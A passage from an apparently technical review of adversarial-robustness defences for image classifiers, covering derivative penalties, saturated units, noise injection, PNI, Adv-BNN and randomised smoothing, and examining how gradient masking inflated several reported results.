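The closest evidence comes from *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), which tested a related penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. For each MNIST network, the paper computed an upper bound on the share of test digits that an attacker could get misclassified by changing each pixel by up to 5% of its range. The spectral norm penalty lowered the measure it penalises from 7.19 to 4.17, but the bound rose from 96.6% to 97.5%. The bound was 71.7% with the Jacobian penalty, which acts on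 ∂y/∂x itself and was tested as a defence in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018). It was 12.6% with Wang and colleagues' own penalty, which limits the range of outputs an attacker can reach within the allowed pixel changes.

Wang and colleagues trained each network only once, and some of the differences may come from how loose the bound is for each network. The two penalties that helped also raised the clean error from 0.9% to between 2% and 3%. Still, as the chain rule would suggest, each layer became less sensitive by its own measure, with no visible benefit for the network as a whole.

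### Saturated units

The sigmoid, an activation function once common in neural networks, is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat except near z = 0. A unit on a flat part is saturated, meaning small changes in z hardly affect its activation. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed training networks so that their units saturate.

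They took the idea from the branches of biological neurons, which often behave like switches. Only about ten to a hundred incoming signals can add up linearly there, whereas an adversarial attack depends on adding up a very large number of small changes. Nayebi and Ganguli considered the contractive penalty but thought it expensive for wide layers and harmful to accuracy. They adapted a cheaper one from earlier work on autoencoders:

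R = λ · Σ φ(z)  (sum over all units in all layers)

Here z is a unit's input before the activation function, and φ(z) measures how far the unit is from saturation. For a ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), so training pushes units towards being switched off. For a sigmoid, φ(z) = σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), which is the sigmoid's derivative, so the penalty shrinks the derivatives that an attacker multiplies together in backpropagation. Training worked only if λ started at zero and rose gradually.

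Nayebi and Ganguli tested three kinds of network on MNIST, using FGSM with a budget of 0.25 in the maximum norm.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean → FGSM (%) | Adversarial training, clean → FGSM (%) | Saturated, clean → FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6 → 0 | 92.3 → 81.7 | 97.0 → 94.4 |
| ReLU | 98.1 → 0.4 | 92.3 → 91.0 | 95.2 → 94.6 |
| Convolutional | 99.4 → 5.6 | 99.3 → 83.8 | 99.3 → 98.5 |

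The saturated networks beat networks trained on FGSM examples, a weak form of adversarial training, without training on any adversarial examples themselves. They also resisted iterative attacks. In several cases, such as trying to turn a 3 into a 7, gradient descent failed even after 30 million steps. A second-order attack, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, usually fooled an ordinary network in one or two steps but failed in most cases on the saturated network after 1,000 steps.

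To find out why, Nayebi and Ganguli gradually changed an image of one digit into an image of another and recorded the output. In the saturated network, the output stayed flat over long distances and then changed abruptly. They argued that such flatness would make it hard for a gradient-based attacker to make progress, which may well be true. But their argument is about how easily an attacker can find the boundary between two labels, not how far away the boundary is. Multiplying the output weights of the two-input network by 1,000, as in the previous section, likewise made its gradient vanish without moving the boundary.

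Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, found this problem in saturated networks within weeks. They trained their own sigmoid and ReLU networks with the penalty and confirmed that FGSM hardly affected them. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, small enough to be rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the remaining images, the attack succeeded 62% of the time.

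Brendel and Bethge reduced the gain of the sigmoids, the factor k in σ(k·z). The activations stay close to 0 or 1, but the gradient becomes large enough to compute. They built FGSM examples with this lower-gain copy and then gave them to the original saturated network. In the ReLU network, the final step that turns logits into probabilities was saturated, so they scaled down the logits.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Plain FGSM (%) | FGSM with stabilised gradients (%) |
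|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98.0 | 2.5 | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7 | 0.2 | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

A single step was enough, so the long iterative attacks had probably failed for numerical reasons too. Nayebi and Ganguli had noted that the image kept changing during those attacks, but rounding errors can also change an image without moving it closer to a boundary.

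Nayebi and Ganguli also gave an argument that does not involve gradients. Saturated networks have heavy-tailed weights, with a few very large and many near zero. In a linear classifier that compares an input with two perpendicular prototypes w₁ and w₂, an attacker who starts from w₁ needs a perturbation with a maximum norm of at least ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁ to change the classification. Relative to the typical size of the input, this threshold was almost 40% higher with heavy-tailed weights than with normally distributed ones. The effect may be real, but it did not protect the networks that Brendel and Bethge trained, which had similarly heavy-tailed weights.

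Brendel and Bethge's refutation is limited because they could not be certain, without the original code, that their attack would work on the original networks, and they did not test a convolutional network. They concluded that it had "yet to be shown" that the robustness was more than a numerical effect. Nayebi and Ganguli still bear the burden of proof and do not appear to have published a reply.

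The case matters for every penalty that shrinks derivatives. The change in the score under attack is the sum of the derivatives along the whole path from x to x + δ:

s(x + δ) − s(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇s(x + tδ) · δ dt

A penalty measured at the training images acts only at the start of the path, where t = 0. Training can therefore reduce the penalty and leave the attacker without gradients, but not move the decision boundary. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, had the same weakness. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) describes how attackers bypassed it by using the logits instead of the saturated probabilities.

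Such penalties may still help. The input-gradient penalty that Lee and Chandrakasan tested was almost as effective against their corrected attack as against the original. But a failed gradient attack is poor evidence that any of these penalties works.

### Steadying the units that an attack moves most

Measuring how far a unit actually moves under attack avoids relying on a derivative at a single point. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, compared each image x with its attacked version x′:

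sensitivity of unit m = average over images of ‖hₘ(x) − hₘ(x′)‖₁ / d

In these convolutional networks, a unit is a whole channel, a grid of d activations computed with the same weights. The unit's sensitivity to the input is measured in the direction the attacker chose.

A unit's sensitivity was only loosely related to how much it contributed to the error. In the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues also ranked units by their contribution to the wrong label's logit, a measure that also depends on the weights after the unit. This ranking and the ranking by sensitivity had an average correlation of 0.43. The network also needed the sensitive units to classify clean images. When the researchers scaled the most sensitive tenth of the units down to about 70% of their normal output, accuracy on clean images collapsed, while scaling down the same number of other units had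 little effect.

They therefore tried to steady these units instead of removing them. Their method picks the most sensitive 10% of units in each of the last six convolutional layers of an ordinary network. It then fine-tunes those layers on

adversarial training loss + λ · Σ ‖hₘ(x) − hₘ(x′)‖₁ / d  (sum over the chosen units)

with λ = 5 and PGD supplying x′. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. NAttack is a black-box attack that needs only the network's outputs.

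| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | NAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 37.4 | 42.6 |
| With penalty on random 10% of units | 83.5 | 35.5 | 43.3 |
| With penalty on all units | 85.2 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| With penalty on most sensitive 10% | 86.0 | 39.6 | 44.5 |

The gain over adversarial training was 2.2 points under PGD, with slightly better clean accuracy. On a 200-label subset of ImageNet, the gain was 1.6 points. The choice of units seems to matter, because steadying randomly chosen units made the network less robust to PGD.

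Rescaling could weaken this penalty too, because it is based on raw changes in activation. Shrinking a layer's activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the network's output. Zhang and colleagues defined a version relative to the size of the activations, but used it only for analysis. The adversarial training loss provides some protection, since rescaling alone does not reduce it.

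The black-box attacks did less damage than PGD, so the results show no obvious gradient masking, but none of the attacks was adaptive. An attacker who knew the method could try to change the label through the 90% of units that the penalty does not apply to. Ten steps of PGD are also too few to confirm a difference of two points, and nobody seems to have published an independent re-test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a newer paper on hidden activations, reports better robustness under AutoAttack, a stricter test, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

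### How far a unit must move to change the label

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, measured unit-to-output sensitivity instead. For unit i and input x, they asked how much someone would have to change the unit's activation, with everything else in its layer fixed, to change the label:

Δ(i, x) = the smallest |δ| for which adding δ to hᵢ changes the label

A large Δ means low sensitivity. The definition involves no attack on the input and no norm, so Suri and Evans hoped that a penalty based on it would protect against several kinds of attack at once. In the last hidden layer, it has a simple formula. If the correct label y leads a rival label j by z_y − z_j, and w(i, j) is the weight from unit i to label j, the unit has to move by

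δ = (z_y − z_j) / (w(i, j) − w(i, y))

In the two-input network, the score is 0.2 and each output weight has size 1, so Δ is 0.2 for both units. Doubling the first-layer weights and halving the output weights raises Δ to 0.4 without making the network safer. Suri and Evans had much the same problem when they trained directly for a large Δ, because training tended to inflate the logits or shrink the weights to almost nothing.

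They replaced the direct penalty with two terms computed from the last layer:

R = λ₁ · mean |w(i, y) − w(i, j)| + λ₂ · mean |hᵢ · (w(i, y) − w(i, j))| / Σh

Each mean covers only the k units with the largest values. The λ₁ term penalises heavy reliance on one unit for any label, and the λ₂ term penalises any unit's contributing a large share of the lead over the rival. Both terms fall if the last layer's weights shrink while its activations grow. Neither limits how far an attacker can move the activations by changing the input.

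Suri and Evans also turned their measure into an attack. They computed the logits the network would produce if one unit moved by Δ, then searched for an input within the budget that produced those logits. The full version tries the 16 most sensitive units separately and counts a success if any attempt works. The table compares its success rates on CIFAR-10 with those of 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Lower rates are better for the defender.

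| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Budget 8/255, PGD → 16 units (%) | Euclidean budget 0.5, PGD → 16 units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97.8 → 97.7 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm | 86.7 | 71.2 → 66.7 | 34.8 → 31.8 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 78.3 | 50.7 → 47.9 | 34.4 → 33.1 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 92.9 | 49.5 → 66.9 | 40.8 → 45.5 |

The 16-unit attack shows that the penalised network is clearly less robust than the one adversarially trained in the maximum norm. The penalised network keeps its clean accuracy and, under PGD, slightly outperforms adversarial training at 8/255, as Suri and Evans pointed out. But PGD evidently missed many adversarial examples, since this is the only network in the table on which the 16-unit attack did better than PGD, and at 8/255 the difference is 17 points.

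Suri and Evans also reported that adversarial examples built on a standard network often fooled the penalised one, which is another warning sign. They suspected that the two networks had similar boundaries between labels, which would mean that the penalty had not moved those boundaries much. The 16-unit attack was adaptive in that it used the measure behind the penalty, but they had not designed it to break this network and did not develop it further. They say that their penalty does not match the best robustness of its time. There appears to be no independent re-test, and one could well find lower robustness.

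Their measurements also showed that standard and adversarially trained networks had similar distributions of Δ, so robust networks were not noticeably less sensitive from the last hidden layer to the output. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training greatly reduced the sensitivity of hidden units to the input. In one late layer, PGD at 8/255 changed the activations by 118% of their original size in an ordinary network and by 42% in an adversarially trained one. The two studies used different networks, but together they suggest that adversarial training works mainly by making hidden units less sensitive to the input, which a penalty on the last layer does not do.

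### Random noise and a claim to withstand adaptive attacks

Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, made the boldest claim of the group, that their defence resists attackers who know exactly how it works. It measures input-to-unit sensitivity with random changes. For each training image, the method draws N random points at a Euclidean distance ρ and adds up how much the activations differ:

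R = Σ |hₘ(x + rⱼ) − hₘ(x)| / (N · ρ · n)  (sum over units m and random changes rⱼ)

Here n is the number of units in the layer. The sum covers the logits and the ReLU units in every layer, so the penalty applies along the whole path from input to output. Fidel and colleagues added the Jacobian penalty to push the decision boundaries away from the training images. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network with 92.4% clean accuracy for another 100 epochs with ρ = 3, after which its clean accuracy was 89.0%.

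Random changes approximate an attack poorly. For a linear function of 3,072 pixel values, a random change typically has about 1/55 of the effect of the worst change of the same length. Reducing one effect also reduces the other if the function is linear, but over a distance of 3 a network's output can barely change in nearly all directions and still change sharply in the few that an attacker needs.

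The paper describes one aim as making adversarial examples "harder to find", and predicts that the activation penalty will bring the gradients of the loss close to zero around the training data. This is deliberate gradient masking, and the Jacobian penalty is included to counter attackers who do not need gradients.

Fidel and colleagues tested several attacks with Euclidean budgets of up to 20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 10 is twenty times the usual one and allows an average change of about 46 brightness steps per colour value. Under the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change that gives a wrong label the highest logit, the network with both penalties kept 64% accuracy at a budget of 3 and 63% at 10. It is suspicious that accuracy barely fell when an already huge budget more than tripled, and the transfer results confirm the suspicion.

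| CIFAR-10 training | PGD on the network itself, budget 3 → 10 (%) | PGD examples from an undefended network, budget 3 → 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty only | 41 → 7 | 80 → 60 |
| Activation penalty only | 83 → 79 | 32 → 21 |
| Both penalties | 73 → 67 | 53 → 22 |

With the activation penalty, adversarial examples borrowed from the undefended network reduce accuracy more than a white-box attack does, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. This does not happen with the Jacobian penalty alone. The undefended network's accuracy on the borrowed examples was 29% and 20%, so they worked almost as well on the network with the activation penalty as on the network they came from. Fidel and colleagues concluded that transfer attacks do not work, which fits their results for C&W examples but not for PGD examples.

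They also cited HopSkipJump, an attack that follows the boundary between labels using only the predicted label. The network with both penalties kept 68% accuracy against it at a budget of 10. But the undefended network kept 44%, even though a C&W attack aimed at a chosen wrong label reduced its accuracy to zero. HopSkipJump had therefore clearly not run long enough to be informative.

Two attacks were meant to be adaptive. One restarted C&W up to 400 times from random points, and the other averaged each gradient over ten random points near the current image. Neither made much difference. Averaging helps when gradients are noisy, but this penalty makes them small. The ten points also lay within 0.01 of an image that training was meant to surround with a flat region of radius 3. An attack aimed at the actual weakness might start from a transferred example, which would already be outside much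 of that region.

Gradient masking can occur without any special mechanism at test time. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2025) describes ordinary differentiable networks, trained for about one epoch with a small learning rate, that were unusually resistant even to AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and it attributes this to gradient masking. Fidel and colleagues argued that their defence is inherently hard to attack adaptively because it adds no test-time mechanism that an attacker would have to get around, but the lack of such a mechanism does not rule out masking.

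The MNIST results are more credible. Under the C&W attack at a budget of 1, the network kept 75% accuracy with both penalties, compared with 27% with the Jacobian penalty alone and 11% with the activation penalty alone. Accuracy fell to 10% at a budget of 5, and attacks on the network itself did more damage than transferred ones, as expected. The combination may therefore offer some protection on simple images. Nobody seems to have re-tested it independently, but the designers' transfer results on CIFAR-10 show that its robust accuracy there is at most 53% at a budget of 3 and 22% at a budget of 10.

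## Noise injected during training as a sensitivity penalty

When Gu and Rigazio trained an MNIST network with random noise and no penalty, they got about four fifths of the gain from their penalty. Averaged over many draws, small random noise changes the training loss in almost the same way as a penalty on squared sensitivity, which helps explain this result. Noise also takes less computation because it needs no extra derivatives.

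### From noise to a penalty

Suppose a designer adds a random vector ξ to each training input. Its entries are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², so σ is the typical size of the change to one pixel. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion gives the new loss:

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + Σ ξᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½ Σ ξᵢξⱼ · ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The middle term averages to zero because each ξᵢ does. In the last term, products of two different entries also average to zero, while each squared entry averages σ². That leaves

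average of L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ½σ² · Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and Tr(H), its trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries ∂²L/∂xᵢ².

The slope of the loss, which an attacker follows, has dropped out. The sensitivity of the output comes back in because the loss is itself a curved function of that output. For the squared error L = ½(y − t)², with output y and target t, the chain rule gives

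Tr(H) = ‖∇ₓy‖² + (y − t) · Σ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

The first part is the squared sensitivity of the output to the input. The second part can be negative, so the sum may be unsafe to minimise directly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the second part hardly matters at the end of training. By then the output differs from the average target for each input by only order σ², so the second part adds only about σ⁴ to the loss. Individual errors can still be large if they average out. The argument assumes plenty of data and a flexible network. In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero anyway, except where a unit switches on or off.

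Training with input noise is therefore roughly the same as adding the penalty ‖∇ₓy‖² with strength λ = ½σ². Bishop derived a similar result for the cross-entropy loss. For a network with one score s, which gives class A the probability p, the penalty is

½σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇ₓs‖²

Real noise penalises overconfidence more than the formula suggests. In the formula, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident, so overconfidence can reduce this penalty too. If we multiply the output weights of the two-input network from the first section by 1,000, the formula gives practically no penalty. But noise with σ = 0.03 still pushes the input across the boundary about 9% of the time, and the resulting huge losses bring the average loss to about 6.4. The expansion fails because the noise reaches a region where the loss has a different shape.

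### Noise on hidden units

The same steps work for noise inside the network. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, added independent noise of variance σₖ² to the input and every hidden layer. For squared error, the main part of the resulting penalty is

R = ½ Σ σₖ² · ‖Jₖ‖²  (sum over the input, k = 0, and the hidden layers)

Here Jₖ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations in layer k, and ‖Jₖ‖², the sum of their squares, measures unit-to-output sensitivity. With cross-entropy, each derivative again gets less weight when the network is more confident in its prediction.

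The full effect of the noise also includes a remainder made of higher derivatives. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, Camuto and colleagues found that R was larger than this remainder before training and throughout the first 100 steps. They also trained networks with R in place of the noise. These had nearly the same test loss as the noisy networks throughout training, and their loss had similar curvature. R therefore seems to describe the effect of the noise well, at least in networks of this modest size.

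R penalises sensitivity most heavily in the layers near the output. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of layer k to the layer before it is a factor in each of J₀, J₁, …, Jₖ₋₁, so it enters R k times. These may be the wrong layers for a defence to target, since the measurements in the previous section suggested that adversarial training mainly reduces the sensitivity of hidden units to the input and changes the last layer little.

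### Noise on weights

In the early 1990s, Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, applied the expansion to weights. They had analog chips in mind, whose weights are never quite accurate. Their noise was proportional to the weight, so each w became w + ξ·w, and the main penalty was

R = ½σ² Σ (w · ∂y/∂w)²  (sum over all weights)

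The two-input network shows why scaling the noise this way matters. For each kind of noise, the table gives the sum of squares penalised in the score. The last column gives the same sum after the rescaling from the first section, which doubles the first-layer weights and halves the output weights.

| Kind of noise | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, fixed size | 25 | 25 |
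| Hidden units, fixed size | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hidden units, proportional to activation | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, fixed size | 2.04 | 4.26 |
| Weights, proportional to weight | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Fixed-size noise on hidden units is the only kind whose effect a network can avoid by rescaling, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' report that activations grew very large. Proportional noise, which includes dropout (the subject of the next section), grows along with the activations or weights. Rescaling also changes the effect of fixed-size weight noise, but reducing it in one layer increases it in another, and no such rescaling brings the sum below about 2.04.

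Weight noise is not a substitute for input noise, even though it resists rescaling. Murray and Edwards pointed out that changing one input affects all the weights leaving that input together, whereas weight noise affects each weight separately. Also, when a pixel is black (zero), the output does not depend on the weights attached to it, so noise on those weights adds nothing to the penalty, even though an attacker can still brighten the pixel.

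Murray and Edwards trained 35 networks at each of five noise levels. Networks trained with weight noise coped better with the random removal of up to a quarter of their weights. In a task of finding eyes in photographs of faces, the share of correct answers on new images rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with 40% noise, although the expansion is no longer accurate at that level. A letter-recognition network also became more tolerant of random noise on its input. They did not test deliberately chosen input changes, and research on adversarial examples for neural networks began two decades later.

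They predict that training with weight noise favours hidden units that are firmly on or off, because the penalty for weights into a hidden layer contains the squared slope of the sigmoid. This may weaken the case for weight noise as a defence, since saturated units like these deprived attackers of gradients in Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. Weight noise could therefore cause gradient masking even if the designer switches it off after training.

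Weight noise also improves modern networks' performance on ordinary test images, and the details of the noise seem to matter little. In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels. Its test error was 69.9% without noise and 62.4% when every weight received the same amount of noise. The best of three more elaborate schemes reached 62.1%. Averaging over 128 noise draws per training step was no better than using one. On two text datasets, the gain from noise was at most 0.11 percentage points. These results are all for unaltered data, so they give no reason to expect robustness to adversarial inputs.

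Giving each image its own noise, instead of sharing one draw across a batch, did help, lowering the best error from 65.1% to 62.4%. Leblanc and colleagues did this with little computation by using the fact that, for one input x to a linear layer, independent noise of variance σ² on the weights has the same effect as noise of variance σ²‖x‖² on the layer's outputs. Weight noise is therefore a kind of hidden-unit noise that grows with the size of the layer's input.

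### Random changes and worst-case changes

An attacker chooses the direction of the change, and noise does not. Take a linear score with gradient g and d inputs. The worst change of Euclidean length ε lowers the score by ε‖g‖. A random change of the same length is equally likely to point in any of the d directions, so its squared effect averages ε²‖g‖²/d, and

typical effect of a random change ≈ ε‖g‖ / √d

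The worst change therefore has √d times the effect of a typical random one. This is the factor of 55 from the previous section for CIFAR-10, and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The gap is similar in the maximum norm. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the typical effect is ε‖g‖₂, while the attacker achieves ε‖g‖₁. The ratio is again √d if all entries of g have the same size. For CIFAR-10, it is about 44 if the entries follow a bell curve, and smaller if a few pixels dominate.

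*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the square-root gap for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) gave bounds for nonlinear classifiers that depend on how sharply the boundary between labels curves. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) reported that the gap is typically of square-root order for the best deep networks of the time, even on ImageNet.

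The small-noise penalty targets the right quantity, because ‖∇ₓy‖ is the sensitivity that an attacker with a Euclidean budget exploits, but it penalises that quantity very weakly. In the two-input network, moving each input by 0.03 in the worst direction raised the loss by 0.100, whereas noise with σ = 0.03 raises it by only 0.003 on average. The gap between random and worst directions explains little of this difference, because the network has just two inputs. The rest arises because the slope's contribution averages to zero, which leaves only the effect of curvature.

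A designer could make the noise stronger, but Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of ε on every pixel to move a linear score as much as an attack of length ε. At the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, that is half the full brightness range, enough to hide much of the image. The expansion also no longer applies to noise this strong, and a network can perform well on average over such noise while its output still changes steeply in a few directions. With an explicit penalty, the designer can raise λ without damaging the images, but the penalty still measures sensitivity only at the training images.

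Experience with analog hardware suggests a similar limit. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) compared ways of protecting networks against noisy computation. Training with noise worked best, but only if the training noise resembled the noise in use. An adversarial change to an input is about as different from random noise as a change of the same size can be.

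### Parametric Noise Injection

Some defences leave the noise on at test time, which gives the attacker a second problem, random gradients. He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training set the strength of the noise. Their method, PNI, replaces each value v in a layer by

v + α · η

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's values, and α is a number that the network learns. By default, the noise acts on the weights and each layer has one α. Other versions put it on the input or the activations.

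PNI does not work without adversarial training. With ordinary training, every α fell below 0.01, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. As the derivation above shows, noise adds a positive term to the loss near the end of training, so training will remove the noise if its level is learnable. Khan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, had the same problem with random weights and set a minimum variance to stop the noise from shrinking. They kept the noise on at test time because, they wrote, without it they would lose the purpose of "generating stochastic gradients that mislead the adversary". They tested their defence with FGSM, an iterative attack called DeepFool, and a black-box attack that searches for vulnerable pixels, none of which averages gradients in its usual form.

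He et al. trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PNI and adversarial training and attacked it with seven steps of PGD at 8/255. The network kept 45.9% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training alone, and its clean accuracy was also a point higher. But when they switched off the noise in the trained network, accuracy under PGD dropped to 31.5%, below that of adversarial training alone. The whole advantage therefore depended on randomness during the attack, and training with noise had evidently not made the weights more robust.

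He and colleagues rejected this concern for two reasons: PNI showed none of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs, and it still outperformed adversarial training against a 100-step PGD attack. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the errors from the random draws do not fully cancel over many steps.

Suppose the noise in one entry of the gradient is three times as large as the entry's true value. A single draw then has the right sign 63% of the time. If the attacker moves the pixel by a quarter of the budget at each step, the pixel moves back and forth and ends up, on average, about two thirds of the way to the edge of the budget, however many steps the attack takes. If the attacker instead averages 25 draws at each step, the sign is right 95% of the time and the pixel gets 99% of the way.

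Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran the missing test, using EOT to average 25 gradients at every step. They trained new networks on 100 ImageNet labels, with and without PNI, and attacked each with ten PGD steps and five restarts. These are some of their results at a budget of 4/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, one draw per step (%) | PGD, 25 draws per step (%) |
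|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 78.1 | 50.9 | – |
| With PNI on weights, one α per layer | 82.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| With PNI on weights, one α per weight | 79.8 | 63.4 | 48.0 |
| With PNI on activations, one α per layer | 82.1 | 55.1 | 42.6 |

Popovic and colleagues tested 16 networks with PNI, including six image transformers that classified all 1,000 ImageNet labels. All 16 did better than adversarial training alone under ordinary PGD, but worse under PGD with averaged gradients. The researchers did not re-test the original CIFAR-10 networks, and they relied on He and colleagues for the finding that PNI shows no warning signs. Still, the results are consistent enough to make the original claim of better robustness hard to believe.

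All 16 networks also had higher clean accuracy than the networks without noise. PNI seems to act as a weaker form of adversarial training, with better accuracy on clean images and less robustness. One likely reason is that noisy gradients also weaken the attack used in training, so the network learns from easier examples.

### Adv-BNN

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) combined such a network with adversarial training. Each weight has a learned mean and standard deviation, and a penalty keeps its distribution close to a fixed Gaussian, which stops the noise from vanishing. To classify an image, the network samples its weights 10 to 20 times and averages the predicted probabilities.

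Liu and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, at a maximum-norm budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN kept 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training. On a set of ImageNet images with 143 labels, the figures were 39.3% and 23.0% at a budget of 0.01. They stated that the Bayesian network had no defensive effect by itself, so they attributed the gains to combining it with adversarial training.

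Their attack drew new weights at each step but computed only one gradient from them. They argued that the noise would cancel out over many steps, and found that even 1,000 steps hardly lowered accuracy. As with PNI, that evidence is weak. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. The attack targeted the network that Liu and colleagues had released for STL-10, a set of larger photographs with ten labels. Zimmermann also tuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network, which made it more robust than the version in the original comparison. Accuracy in the table is in percent.

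| Training | Clean | Budget 0.035, one draw → averaged | Budget 0.07, one draw → averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 53.9 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 → 30.3 | 21.1 → 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained with averaged gradients | 53.2 | 38.2 → 31.2 | 31.2 → 13.4 |

At both budgets, averaging the gradients removed Adv-BNN's lead over adversarial training. The released network had six points more clean accuracy at about the same robustness to the smaller budget, so random weights may have some value. The last row supports the explanation suggested for PNI. When the training attack also used averaged gradients, Adv-BNN became more robust but lost its extra clean accuracy. It then beat the ordinary network by 0.6 and 2.6 points, a difference that Zimmermann thought might come from tuning alone. Technical problems with the published code kept him from trying this attack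 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the largest gains had been claimed.

### Noise in the directions an attack uses

If random noise is weak because it spreads over too many directions, a designer could concentrate it in the directions that matter. When the noise has covariance C, so its entries can differ in size and vary together, the expansion gives a penalty of ½ · Tr(C·H), which puts more weight on directions with more noise.

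Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried this, inspired by the variable responses of neurons in the brain. They attacked a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, and recorded how the attack changed the activations in its second layer. They then added noise with the same covariance to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. They compared this with noise that was uncorrelated between units ("diagonal") and noise of equal size in every unit ("equal"), keeping the total variance the same. The table shows the share of images classified correctly at a maximum-norm budget of 0.16.

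| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Equal | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| One gradient step | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Square | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

Shaping the noise clearly helped against the gradient attacks, and finding the right shape may not require an attack. Preble and colleagues measured how plain random noise on the images changed the activations, and when they used that covariance instead, the network was about as robust. The first layers apparently stretch random noise in much the same directions as an attack.

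Stronger noise improved robustness to gradient attacks but lowered clean accuracy. Adversarial training was still better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for the shaped noise. None of the four attacks averages over a defence's random choices unless the evaluator adds that step. Given the results for PNI and Adv-BNN, a noise defence needs a test with averaged gradients before anyone can rely on its figures. The benefit over unshaped noise was also much smaller under Square, the only one of the four attacks that doesn't use gradients.

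### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also give a guarantee that no attack can break. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with strong Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent label. Preble and colleagues credit the guarantee to 2019 work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

Suppose that, under noise of standard deviation σ, the network gives one label with probability p, where p is more than a half. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy images shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The probability of the label can fall only so far. The worst case is a network whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and for that network the new probability is

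Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This stays above a half, so the label cannot change, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the proved radius is 0.32. A higher p gives a larger radius, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a proved radius of 0.95.

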